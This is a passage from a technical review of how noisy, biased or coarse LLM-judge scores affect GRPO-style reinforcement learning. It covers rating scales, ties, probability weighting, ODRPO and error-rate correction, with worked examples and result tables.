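Accuracy fell steadily as the signal shrank, by up to 30.7 points. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the results were much less regular. With noise rates of 0.3 and 0.4, Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2. The Llama model lost more (1.8 points) with lighter noise, so something besides the noise must have affected these runs.

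Gupta and Joshi attribute part of the large losses to the set-up. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty and without clipping. In a short test, restoring the clipping raised accuracy under noise by about six points. But real training runs have fixed budgets too, so slower learning can easily mean lower accuracy at the end. Rad and colleagues ran two passes of GRPO on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B. Their experiment confirmed that the policy improves when the factor 1 − a − b is positive and gets worse when it is negative. With the factor at 0.3, however, accuracy was well short of the clean run's 20.8. Gupta and Joshi give 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, an order that fits the formula for hard prompts.

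### Is noisy data "good enough" or "destructive"?

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reject the view that noise is tolerable. They first rechecked the answer keys from an earlier study, in which a model learned well from keys that were taken from its own mistakes and were supposedly all wrong. Using GPT-5 Pro and checking by hand, they found that at least 16 per cent of the keys were right.

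They removed those and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 problems whose answer keys really were wrong. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean data, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on other competition problems. It was no better than when they rewarded the model only for putting its answer in a box. They also tested natural errors in a task where a model translates questions into database queries. Human annotators had made mistakes in 62 per cent of a 600-question sample, and training on the uncorrected version lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 per cent.

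Gupta and Joshi argue that the two sides studied different kinds of error. Lv et al. and Plesner et al. drew their errors at random. A wrong answer key produces the same error every time the question comes up, so the errors never average out. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were also answers the model already tended to give, which made them easy to learn. The average training reward was 149 per cent higher on the wrong keys than on clean data. By the definitions used here, such errors are bias, not noise. They are still milder than errors tied to a phrase or format that the policy can learn to use on any prompt.

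This explanation is right but incomplete, because the error rate also matters. When it is taken into account, the papers' measurements disagree much less than their titles do. Zhu and Kang's largest losses came from data in which every key was wrong. With 10 per cent wrong keys, the loss was 1.5 points, less than Plesner and colleagues measured when 10 per cent of single responses were randomly flipped, though on a different task. With half the keys wrong, the loss on MATH-500 was a little over three points, close to the 3.8 that Lv and colleagues found with 40 per cent of questions flipped. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong one. Up to 30 per cent wrong keys made little difference in most settings. At 50 per cent, Llama models got worse, and so did Qwen models on graph problems, while Qwen models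 on maths and science tolerated up to 70 per cent.

Zhu and Kang also object that random flips are unrealistic, because a program that checks answers gives the same verdict on a given answer every time. This criticism is fair for the maths experiments but applies less to a language-model judge that samples its output, because its verdicts vary at random.

### How far the results carry over to judges

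Nearly all this evidence comes from Qwen models and tasks with checkable answers. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the rewards with completely random ones and found that this combination makes noise look less harmful than it is elsewhere.

| Policy and test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
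|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |

Of these three cases, only Qwen on maths improved with random rewards. Wu and colleagues conclude that poor rewards are enough only where the model is already strong at the task, so that training just has to bring out an existing ability. Gupta and Joshi list other possible explanations, including that Qwen models saw some of the test problems before training, and consider the question open. Whichever explanation is right, good results for Qwen on maths don't show that a policy could learn an unfamiliar skill from equally noisy scores.

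Two of the experiments come closer to training with a judge. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended requests, using reward models that agreed with human preferences 85, 75 or 65 per cent of the time. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 requests. The policy trained with the 85 per cent model beat the one trained with the 75 per cent model by a net 4 per cent of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65 per cent model by about 25 per cent. The 65 per cent model's scores also varied much less between responses, so its lower accuracy may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

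Plesner and colleagues replaced their Python tests with language-model judges, which read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge produced a policy that peaked at 0.871, not far below the 0.900 from running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 and then got worse while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges ran at temperature 0, so random variation in their verdicts can have caused little of this damage.

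## Does the choice of rating scale change what the policy learns?

A developer can ask a judge for a pass or a fail, or for a score from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100. The choice sets how large the scores are and how many different scores the judge can give. With a few exceptions, the size of the scores has no effect on GRPO, but the number of possible scores matters because it affects which responses tie and how far apart the others are.

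Suppose a judge gives a group of eight responses the scores 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10. The mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the best response gets an advantage of 2.5/1.5, or 1.67. Multiplying every score by ten raises the mean to 75 and the standard deviation to 15, so the best response's advantage is still 25/15, or 1.67.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Correct Is Not Enough* that a lenient judge's extra points also cancel in the version of GRPO used in practice, which adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With this constant, the effect of multiplying every score by the same factor cancels only approximately, but the error is negligible. If the constant is 0.0001, converting the eight scores to a scale from 0 to 1 changes the advantages by less than 0.1%.

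### When the size of the numbers matters

Some algorithms subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, works this way, and so does the *Olmo 3* recipe. Proximal Policy Optimization doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation either, so the size of the scores matters there too unless the developer normalises the rewards. In these methods, multiplying the scores by c multiplies the advantages by c and leaves the KL penalty as it was:

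c × reward term − β × KL = c × (reward term − (β/c) × KL)

The bracket on the right is the original objective with the penalty's weight divided by c. The c outside the bracket only makes the gradients larger, and the Adam optimiser mostly undoes that.

A developer who sets β to 0.001 for scores between 0 and 1, and then feeds in raw scores from 1 to 10, has in effect lowered β to about 0.00011. With scores from 0 to 100, the effective β would be 0.00001.

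Widening the rating scale without changing β, the weight on the KL penalty, can greatly change the policy that training moves toward. In theory, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and two responses' scores differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The better response becomes e¹, or 2.7, times more likely relative to the other than it was before training. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same difference is a full point, and the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Real training runs stop well before this theoretical optimum, but they move toward it. This effect does not arise without a KL penalty, as in *Olmo 3*.

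A fixed pass mark is another exception. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that GRPO can reinforce a wrong answer just because the rest of its group is worse. Their method compares each score with the group's mean or a fixed pass mark, whichever is higher. With a pass mark of 8, the two 8s in the example get zero advantage, and only the 9 and the 10 get positive advantages. If the judge becomes stricter and takes two points off every response, GRPO's advantages stay the same. Under *CoRPO*, the best response, now an 8, gets zero and the other seven get negative advantages. The method therefore depends on the judge's absolute level, which is among the things that shift most easily when a developer rewords the instructions.

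### Adding the judge's score to another reward

Developers often add a judge's score to another reward, such as a check that the response follows a required format. The relative size of the two rewards then matters even in GRPO, because GRPO normalises only their sum.

Suppose four of the eight responses pass the format check and earn one extra point. The format reward then has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. If the two are uncorrelated, their variances add up to 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5, and the judge's scores account for 90 per cent of the total, even if the developer meant the two rewards to count equally.

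Converting the judge's scores to a scale from 0 to 1 divides their standard deviation by nine, to 0.17. The judge's share of the variance drops to 10 per cent, and the format check accounts for the other 90 per cent. The conversion would make no difference if the judge's score were the only reward.

The shares also vary from prompt to prompt, whatever weights the developer writes down. On a prompt where the judge gives all eight responses the same score, the format check decides everything. (Normalising each reward separately before adding them avoids this.)

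### Fewer steps, more ties

The table shows the same eight responses on three scales. For the scale from 1 to 5, each score is halved and rounded up. For pass/fail, a response needs an 8 to pass.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 1 to 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Advantage | −1.67 | −1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Score, 1 to 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
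| Advantage | −1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Pass/fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the 1-to-5 scale, half the responses in the group have no effect on the policy, and training discourages B as strongly as A. Pass/fail verdicts only separate responses rated 7 or lower from those rated 8 or higher, so the policy gains nothing from writing H instead of E. Of the 28 pairs of responses, 2 tie on the longest scale, 8 on the 1-to-5 scale and 12 with pass/fail.

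The pass mark strongly affects what the policy learns. If it were 6, only A would fail. A would get −2.65 and the other seven responses 0.38 each, so training would mostly teach the policy to avoid responses like A. If the pass mark were 10, only H would pass. It would get 2.65, and training would mostly teach the policy to imitate H.

More ties aren't always worse. If C, D, E and F are really equally good, they should tie, as they do on the scale from 1 to 5, and the scale from 1 to 10 turns random noise into advantages. But a coarse scale doesn't remove noise at the boundaries between its steps. If the judge's score for a response varies between 6 and 7 on the longer scale, it would vary between 3 and 4 on the shorter one.

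Real judges convert scores less neatly than this. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) varied the scale's range, whether it included negative numbers and whether it allowed values between the steps. Each change moved scores by about a tenth of the scale and put about one text in five into a different category.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six judges score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They converted the scores to a common range and measured agreement on an index where 1 means identical scores. Agreement averaged about 0.94 on a sentence-similarity task but 0.74 on the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, where it was 0.479 for the weakest judge, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Some of this disagreement is ordinary noise, since the judges ran at temperature 1 and would have given varying scores on a single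 scale too.

### Scores that bunch near the top

A ten-point scale is only useful if the judge uses the different points. The 12 judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* scored pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, where GPT-4 had preferred one response in each pair. The preferred responses often averaged above 8 out of 10, and some judges gave even the rejected ones averages between 7 and 8. The paper's explanation is that most responses look good when a judge sees them on their own.

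Each judge scored the pairs from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10. Averaged over the 12 judges, the results were:

| Percentage of pairs | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response scored higher | 33.8 | 43.2 |
| Tie | 53.2 | 35.6 |
| Preferred response scored lower | 13.0 | 21.2 |

The longer scale removed about a third of the ties, a drop of 17.6 percentage points. Of those, 9.4 points became correct orderings and 8.2 became incorrect ones, close to the 8.8 each expected by chance.

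The judges differed greatly, which the average doesn't show. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the longer scale added 11.1 points of correct orderings and 4.3 points of wrong ones, so the extra steps carried real information. For the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2.5, it added 17.4 points of correct orderings and 17.8 of wrong ones, which is no better than chance. These figures probably understate the judges' accuracy a little, because they treat GPT-4's preferences as correct and those are sometimes wrong.

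In the extreme case, a judge gives every response in the group the same score. Han and colleagues work out what happens then if the judge's score is part of a larger reward. They trained one model to write a plan for solving a coding problem. A second model, which they didn't train, wrote the code from the plan, and tests checked it. The reward for the plan was

0.5 × test result + 0.5 × plan quality × uplift

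The test result is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. Uplift is how much the plan raises the second model's success rate compared with having no plan. Now let the judge give every plan in the group the same quality score, c. If q is the second model's success rate with a given plan and q₀ is its success rate without one, the average reward is

0.5 × (1 + c) × q − 0.5 × c × q₀

The last term is the same for every plan in the group, so it cancels. The rest ranks the plans by q alone, as the tests would have done without a judge.

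This was close to what Han and colleagues saw when they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge. Of 600 scores they logged during training, 573 were the maximum. The resulting system solved 51.5 per cent of the coding problems, against 52.3 per cent when they trained on the tests alone. When they instead used a reward model trained to spot flawed reasoning, the system solved 54.9 per cent. The reward model's training may explain part of that gap, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of bunching alone.

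A judge that lenient would be nearly useless as the only reward. In at least 69 per cent of groups of eight, every response would get the top score, and the policy would learn nothing from them under GRPO. Many of the other groups would have a single lower score, which would get a disproportionately large negative advantage because the other seven scores are tied.

### Using the judge's probabilities

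Lee and colleagues' method of weighting each possible score by its probability can separate responses that would otherwise tie. Suppose a judge puts 60 per cent probability on a score of 8 for each of two responses. For the first, it puts 30 per cent on a 9 and 10 per cent on a 7. For the second, it puts 10 per cent on a 9 and 30 per cent on a 7. Both responses would get an 8 if the most probable score were used, but their weighted scores are 8.2 and 7.8. The weighted scores also contain no sampling noise.

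*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested this on several sets of response pairs. The weighted scores ranked the better response higher at least as often as printed scores from 1 to 10 did for most judges, and improved average accuracy by up to five percentage points. They failed with Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, which didn't follow the instruction to output only a number. They also worked less well with Qwen3-14B, whose probabilities were poorly calibrated.

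Another option in the same paper was to ask the judge whether the response was good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. This also worked for choosing between two responses. But most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the scores bunched at both ends of the scale instead of one.

The paper didn't train a policy on these scores. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) did in *Judging the Judges*, and their results were less encouraging. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions, using the combined probability-weighted scores of two judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, as the reward. The policy scored 0.330 on HealthBench, a set of health questions graded with rubrics, while a policy trained on DeepSeek's ordinary whole-number scores reached 0.338.

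The small drop could have come from probability weighting or from either of two other changes. The weighted scores ran from 1 to 5, because the method needed each rating to be a single token and read only the five most probable tokens, while the ordinary scores ran from 1 to 10. The combined reward also gave more weight to whichever judge was more certain.

Weighted scores almost never tie exactly, which causes a problem in GRPO that wouldn't show up in a study of the judge alone. Eight equally good responses might score between 8.01 and 8.03, and GRPO would still give them full-sized advantages. Scoring the responses again gives nearly the same numbers, so averaging repeated scores doesn't remove the differences. A developer who normally discards tied groups would also have to discard groups whose scores are very close.

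### Which scale agrees best with people?

Several studies compare judges' scores with human ratings on different scales. None of them trained a policy, and they don't agree on a winner.

Li, Zhao and colleagues had 12 graduate students rate 150 items on the same three scales that their judges used. Agreement between the average human score and the average judge score was 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. The order differed between tasks. On MT-Bench, the closest of the six to ordinary chat requests, agreement was highest on 0 to 10 (0.570) and lowest on 0 to 100 (0.470), though each task had only 25 items. People and judges could use fractions on every scale, so the differences don't come from the number of steps.

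Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found a slight advantage for finer scales. Ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. With all ratings converted to a scale from 1 to 7, the average error per sentence was 0.44 points for ratings originally given on scales of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and 0.55 for those given on scales of 1 to 7 or −3 to 3.

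The scale from −3 to 3 was a particular problem, because judges using it rated sentences as more toxic than people did, by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges took zero to mean "neutral" rather than the middle of the scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) also reports unusually high scores on a scale centred on zero. On WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, scores converted to a range from 0 to 100 averaged 86.9 when the scale ran from −5 to 5, compared with 81.9 for 0 to 10 and a low of 76.0 for 0.74 to 1.48.

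These studies are a weak guide to training because they penalise a judge for general leniency, which GRPO removes, and don't measure how well the judge ranks responses to the same prompt.

### True/false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two scales by training policies on each. Every question had its own rubric, and the judge assessed one criterion per call. One scale was true or false, and the other was a rating from 0 to 10 for how fully the response met the criterion. The reward was the weighted total of the criterion scores.

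They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO and groups of eight. They used a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-20B, on about 17,000 medical questions and 16,000 scientific ones. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the policies on two medical and two scientific test sets, for a total of 16 comparisons.

The table gives the average grades. It includes two kinds of true/false judging because Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the judge should give its explanation before or after its verdict.

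| Policy, judge and verdict | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B, weaker judge** | | | | |
| True/false, explanation first | 0.140 | 0.266 | 0.371 | 0.302 |
| True/false, verdict first | 0.153 | 0.275 | 0.414 | 0.346 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.139 | 0.255 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B, stronger judge** | | | | |
| True/false, explanation first | 0.158 | 0.280 | 0.383 | 0.334 |
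| True/false, verdict first | 0.160 | 0.282 | 0.366 | 0.334 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.164 | 0.285 | 0.402 | 0.349 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B, weaker judge** | | | | |
| True/false, explanation first | 0.260 | 0.313 | 0.558 | 0.516 |
| True/false, verdict first | 0.261 | 0.324 | 0.572 | 0.528 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.252 | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.505 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B, stronger judge** | | | | |
| True/false, explanation first | 0.261 | 0.321 | 0.557 | 0.522 |
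| True/false, verdict first | 0.261 | 0.325 | 0.571 | 0.521 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.269 | 0.326 | 0.589 | 0.520 |

Zhang and colleagues compared the ratings with true/false verdicts that follow an explanation. Ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with the stronger judge.

Ten out of 16 is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a result at least that high 23 per cent of the time. Most of the differences are also small compared with the variation between repeated runs. On ResearchQA, for example, the first policy's gain with the weaker judge was 0.029, but the ratings runs alone had a standard deviation of 0.071. Only 5 of the 16 differences exceed the combined standard deviation of the two settings, four in favour of ratings and one against. Seven out of eight is less convincing than it looks, because each trained policy was evaluated on two tests, so the eight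 results come from only four pairs of training set-ups.

The printed instructions for ratings put the score before the explanation, whereas the true/false judge explained first, which complicates the comparison. When the true/false judge also gave its verdict first, ratings won 7 of 8 comparisons with the stronger judge and none of 8 with the weaker one. Ratings therefore keep their advantage with the stronger judge in a fairer comparison, while the weaker judge seems to do better with true/false. This fits the results for the 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 scales, where extra steps helped only if the judge could use them.

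In a check with a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, ratings did better in three of four comparisons. The judge was a copy of the same model, and the comparisons used the best validation scores from each run.

### Are ties the reason?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of ratings mainly to fewer ties. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight training set-ups, and the share of completely tied groups in seven. But complete ties, which waste a group, were already uncommon with the true/false judge. When it gave an explanation before its verdict, 26 to 38 per cent of pairs tied, and only 3 to 8 per cent of groups tied completely. A rubric with several weighted criteria can produce many different totals even when each verdict is just true or false.

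Their own results on explanations also suggest that ties are not the main cause. When the weaker judge gave its verdict before its explanation, ties became more common in all four set-ups, yet the policies did better on all eight tests. With the stronger judge and Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions, leaving out the explanation raised the share of tied pairs from 35 to 69 per cent and the share of completely tied groups from 6 to 39 per cent, but hardly changed the policy's test results.

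Among the three true/false formats, giving the verdict first produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then reach the wrong verdict because of it. Giving the verdict first also made the judges more generous, so they correctly passed more criteria but also passed more that should have failed.

Ratings weren't clearly more accurate than true-or-false verdicts either. Measured against the combined opinion of three stronger models, ratings were more accurate in three of four set-ups with the weaker judge but less accurate in all four with the stronger judge, where they helped the policy most. Ratings were more stable when the judge repeated them in seven of eight set-ups. However, this measure of agreement favours ratings, because a rating that moves from 7 to 8 loses a tenth of a point, while a verdict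 that flips from true to false loses a whole point.

Even fewer studies directly compare numerical ranges in training. Garg and colleagues tried both a four-point scale and one from 0 to 10, but they were training the policy to score other models' solutions, so changing the scale changed the answers the policy had to write as well as its reward. *DR Tulu* used a scale from 0 to 2 without testing alternatives. A useful experiment would train one policy on scores from 1 to 5 and another on scores from 1 to 10, with the same judge and the same instructions apart from the scale.

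## Can the optimiser be made less sensitive to noisy scores?

A developer can change how the training algorithm converts a group's scores into advantages without changing the judge. The simplest change is to leave out the division by the group's standard deviation, as *Olmo 3* does. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this on open-ended prompts, with scores from a trained reward model. Without the division, the policy won more comparisons on two sets of chat requests, and its responses were more varied. On maths problems with exact pass/fail rewards, the division made little difference. The paper's explanation is that the division inflates small, mostly random differences in score.

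Leaving out the division shrinks the effect of small errors but gives large ones more weight. In a group of seven 5s and a 10, the 10 gets an advantage of 4.375, whether or not the judge made a mistake.

### Splitting one score into thresholds

Patel and colleagues designed ODRPO (Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization) to contain the errors of an erratic judge. It replaces a score from 1 to 10 with ten pass/fail results: whether the score is at least 1, at least 2, and so on. A response with a 7 passes the first seven thresholds and fails the last three. The algorithm then takes four steps for each group:

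1. Calculate μ, the share of the group that passes each threshold.
2. Give each response an advantage at each threshold, as GRPO would for a pass/fail reward: (result − μ) / √(μ(1 − μ)). A threshold that every response passes, or every response fails, contributes zero.
3. Multiply each advantage by the threshold's weight.
4. Add up the results for the ten thresholds.

The "Gini" weight for threshold k is √k × (0.1 + 4μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the share of the group's responses that pass the threshold. The part in brackets peaks at 1.1 when half the responses pass and falls to 0.54 when one in eight does. The √k factor gives higher thresholds more weight. A second scheme, Gini-Median, also reduces the weight of thresholds below the group's median score, so that training concentrates on levels the policy hasn't yet mastered.

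Patel and colleagues argue that this limits a stray score's effect to a few thresholds, whereas under GRPO a stray score distorts the mean and standard deviation for the whole group.

### A stray 10 among seven 5s

Suppose eight responses all deserve a 5, but the judge gives one of them a 10. GRPO gives that response an advantage of 2.65, as it does whenever one response in a group of eight scores higher than the other seven and those seven are tied.

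Under ODRPO, all eight responses pass thresholds 1 to 5, so these thresholds contribute nothing. Only the stray response passes thresholds 6 to 10, and it gets an advantage of 2.65 at each. Without weights, its total is 13.2, five times its advantage under GRPO. The Gini weights for these thresholds run from 1.32 to 1.70 and raise the total to 20.0. Gini-Median gives the same result because all five thresholds are above the median.

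Patel and colleagues then rescale the totals with a step from *GDPO* (2026), a method for training on several rewards at once. This batch normalisation subtracts the mean advantage of all 512 responses and divides by the advantages' standard deviation. The subtraction changes nothing because each group's advantages already average zero. The division puts all groups on one scale, whereas GRPO scales each group separately. The stray response's final advantage therefore depends on the other 63 groups.

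The table shows two invented batches. In the varied batch, the other groups each have the scores 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10. In the narrow batch, they each have four 7s and four 8s.

| Stray score and batch | GRPO | ODRPO, no weights | ODRPO, Gini weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, varied batch | 2.65 | 3.61 | 2.44 |
| 10, narrow batch | 2.65 | 11.28 | 6.20 |
| 6, varied batch | 2.65 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
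| 6, narrow batch | 2.65 | 2.65 | 1.13 |

ODRPO can greatly reduce the effect of a small scoring error in a group of equally good responses. It doesn't reliably limit the effect of a large error, because it has no equivalent of GRPO's cap of 2.65.

When the judge misscores one response, ODRPO is better at preserving the differences between the others. Suppose four responses deserve a 5 and four a 6, but the judge gives one of the 6s a 10. Under GRPO, the gap between the advantages of the 5s and the remaining 6s shrinks from 2 to 0.63. Under ODRPO without weights, the gap stays at 2 before batch normalisation, because the same four responses still pass threshold 6. One unusual group in 64 usually changes the common scale only slightly, so batch normalisation preserves most of the gap.

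Patel and colleagues also prove that ODRPO increases a single well-defined objective, which GRPO isn't guaranteed to do when scores have three or more levels. But they acknowledge that batch normalisation and the Gini-Median weights each break this guarantee. Since they used batch normalisation in their experiments, the proof doesn't cover the policies they trained.

### ODRPO's results with a real judge

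Patel and colleagues trained two policies with the judge whose noise they had measured, Qwen3-30B at temperature 1. They applied ODRPO to GRPO and to MaxRL, an algorithm that divides by the group's mean score instead of its standard deviation. The table gives each policy's average over three tests: FACTS-grounding-v2 (faithfulness to a supplied document), Alpaca-Evals (805 general requests) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

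| Policy and algorithm | Without ODRPO | ODRPO, Gini | ODRPO, Gini-Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 0.4691 | 0.4749 (+1.2%) | 0.4807 (+2.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 0.4451 | 0.4579 (+2.9%) | 0.4597 (+3.3%) |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 0.4421 | 0.4477 (+1.3%) | 0.4486 (+1.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 0.4379 | 0.4483 (+2.4%) | 0.4524 (+3.3%) |

ODRPO improved the average in all eight comparisons and added no measurable training time. Gemini models graded the first two tests and a program graded the third, so the gains aren't limited to the training judge's own scores.

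The much larger gain of 14.8 per cent in the paper's abstract is for Qwen2.5-7B on FACTS-grounding-v2 alone, where ODRPO raised MaxRL's score from 0.1419 to 0.1629, or 2.1 percentage points. Plain GRPO scored 0.1904 on the same test, and the same ODRPO policy did worse than plain MaxRL on IFEval.

Patel and colleagues do not report how much results vary between repeated runs, so gains of one or two per cent are hard to interpret. The reward in their Qwen2.5-7B GRPO run crashed partway through training, while the ODRPO runs stayed stable. This could be a real advantage of ODRPO or bad luck in the GRPO run.

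The weights made little difference to the average score. Without them, ODRPO averaged 0.4778 with Qwen2.5-7B and GRPO, between the two weighted versions, and had the highest Alpaca-Evals score of the three. But in both invented batches, unweighted ODRPO gave a stray 10 more influence than plain GRPO did. If the improvement is real, the main reason is more likely to be ODRPO's weaker response to small scoring errors than its handling of large outliers.

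### One score with ODRPO or many without it?

In another experiment, Patel and colleagues had the judge score each response 1, 8, 16 or 32 times and used the most frequent score as the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with MaxRL, with and without ODRPO, and compared the policies on Alpaca-Evals.

Plain MaxRL scored 0.5323 with one score per response and peaked at 0.5463 with 16. ODRPO with Gini-Median weights reached 0.5721 with a single score, which suggests that a better algorithm can replace repeated scoring.

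MaxRL was a poor baseline, which weakens the comparison. Plain GRPO with one score per response reached 0.5691 on the same test, so it also beat MaxRL with 16 scores. The experiment doesn't show how ODRPO compares with repeated scoring under GRPO. With 805 requests, each result also has a sampling error of about 1.7 percentage points, and ODRPO led the best MaxRL run by 2.6 points.

MaxRL may be particularly vulnerable to a noisy judge. Budianu and Bejar point out in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* that, with pass/fail rewards, MaxRL gives the most weight to rare successes. A single pass in a group of eight gets an advantage of 7, even if the judge passed that response by mistake. ODRPO doesn't remove this problem, since it turns each score into pass/fail results. Combined with MaxRL, it would give the stray 10 among seven 5s an advantage of 7 at each of five thresholds,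 or 35 in total before weighting and batch normalisation.

Repeated scoring still helped ODRPO. With Gini-Median weights, its result rose from 0.5721 with one judge score per response to 0.5982 with 32, so the algorithm hadn't fully removed the effect of the judge's noise.

ODRPO needs ordered, discrete scores but no estimate of the judge's error rates. It cannot distinguish a biased score from a deserved one. If the judge consistently gives self-praising responses two extra points, those responses pass two more thresholds.

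### Capping the influence of a score

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) replaces the group's mean with an average that resists outliers and limits how much any one response can affect the scale of the advantages. Its offline test added artificial errors to saved scores from a trained reward model.

An error of four standard deviations made the scale used by standard GRPO 6.9 times as large, and the unaffected responses kept only 14.5 per cent of the original differences between their advantages. With the bounded version, the scale became 1.9 times as large and those responses kept 52.9 per cent. The outlier-resistant average did not help on its own. Under heavier contamination, it kept 3.5 per cent of the differences, compared with 3.6 per cent for standard GRPO. These figures describe advantages calculated from fixed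 responses, so they don't measure how much better a trained policy would be. The scores also did not come from a prompted judge.

### Correcting for known error rates

For pass/fail rewards, El Mansouri and colleagues estimate how often the scorer makes mistakes and then remove the average effect. With a and b again as the false-positive and false-negative rates, and a verdict of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail,

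corrected reward = (verdict − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, a pass becomes a reward of 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. Correct responses then average 1 and incorrect ones 0, as they would with a perfect scorer.

To estimate the error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20 per cent of the training problems, for which they had correct answers. They altered numbers or planted bugs in half of the answers, then counted how often the scorer accepted the altered ones and rejected the unaltered ones. By their formula, estimating 1 − a − b to within 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 1,800 correct and 1,800 incorrect answers when the true value is 0.7, and about 9,700 of each when it is 0.3.

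The correction alone has no effect in standard GRPO, because it only rescales and shifts the rewards, which leaves the advantages unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also change the divisor in the advantage calculation. They take the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the variance that the scorer's errors are expected to add, and divide by the square root of the result.

Suppose four of eight responses pass, with the same error rates as before. The corrected rewards have a variance of 0.58, of which errors account for about 0.27. Subtracting the unrounded figures leaves 0.32, whose square root is 0.56. A passing response's advantage rises from 1 to 1.27. In small groups, the remaining variance can be negative, so the method sets a minimum for it.

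### How much did the correction help?

El Mansouri and colleagues used two trained reward models to score answers to GSM8K's school maths problems, then converted the continuous scores to pass or fail. The Llama-based reward model had a false-positive rate of 0.216 and a false-negative rate of 0.324. The other, AceMath, rarely accepted a wrong answer (0.020) but rejected many correct ones (0.392). Dr. GRPO is the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

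| Policy and algorithm | Reward model | Uncorrected accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | AceMath | 52.52 | 59.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | Llama-based | 63.98 | 68.50 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | AceMath | 70.90 | 73.20 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | Llama-based | 72.61 | 74.88 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | AceMath | 72.37 | 75.18 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | Llama-based | 76.47 | 79.12 |

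The largest gain was 6.7 points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53 per cent of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

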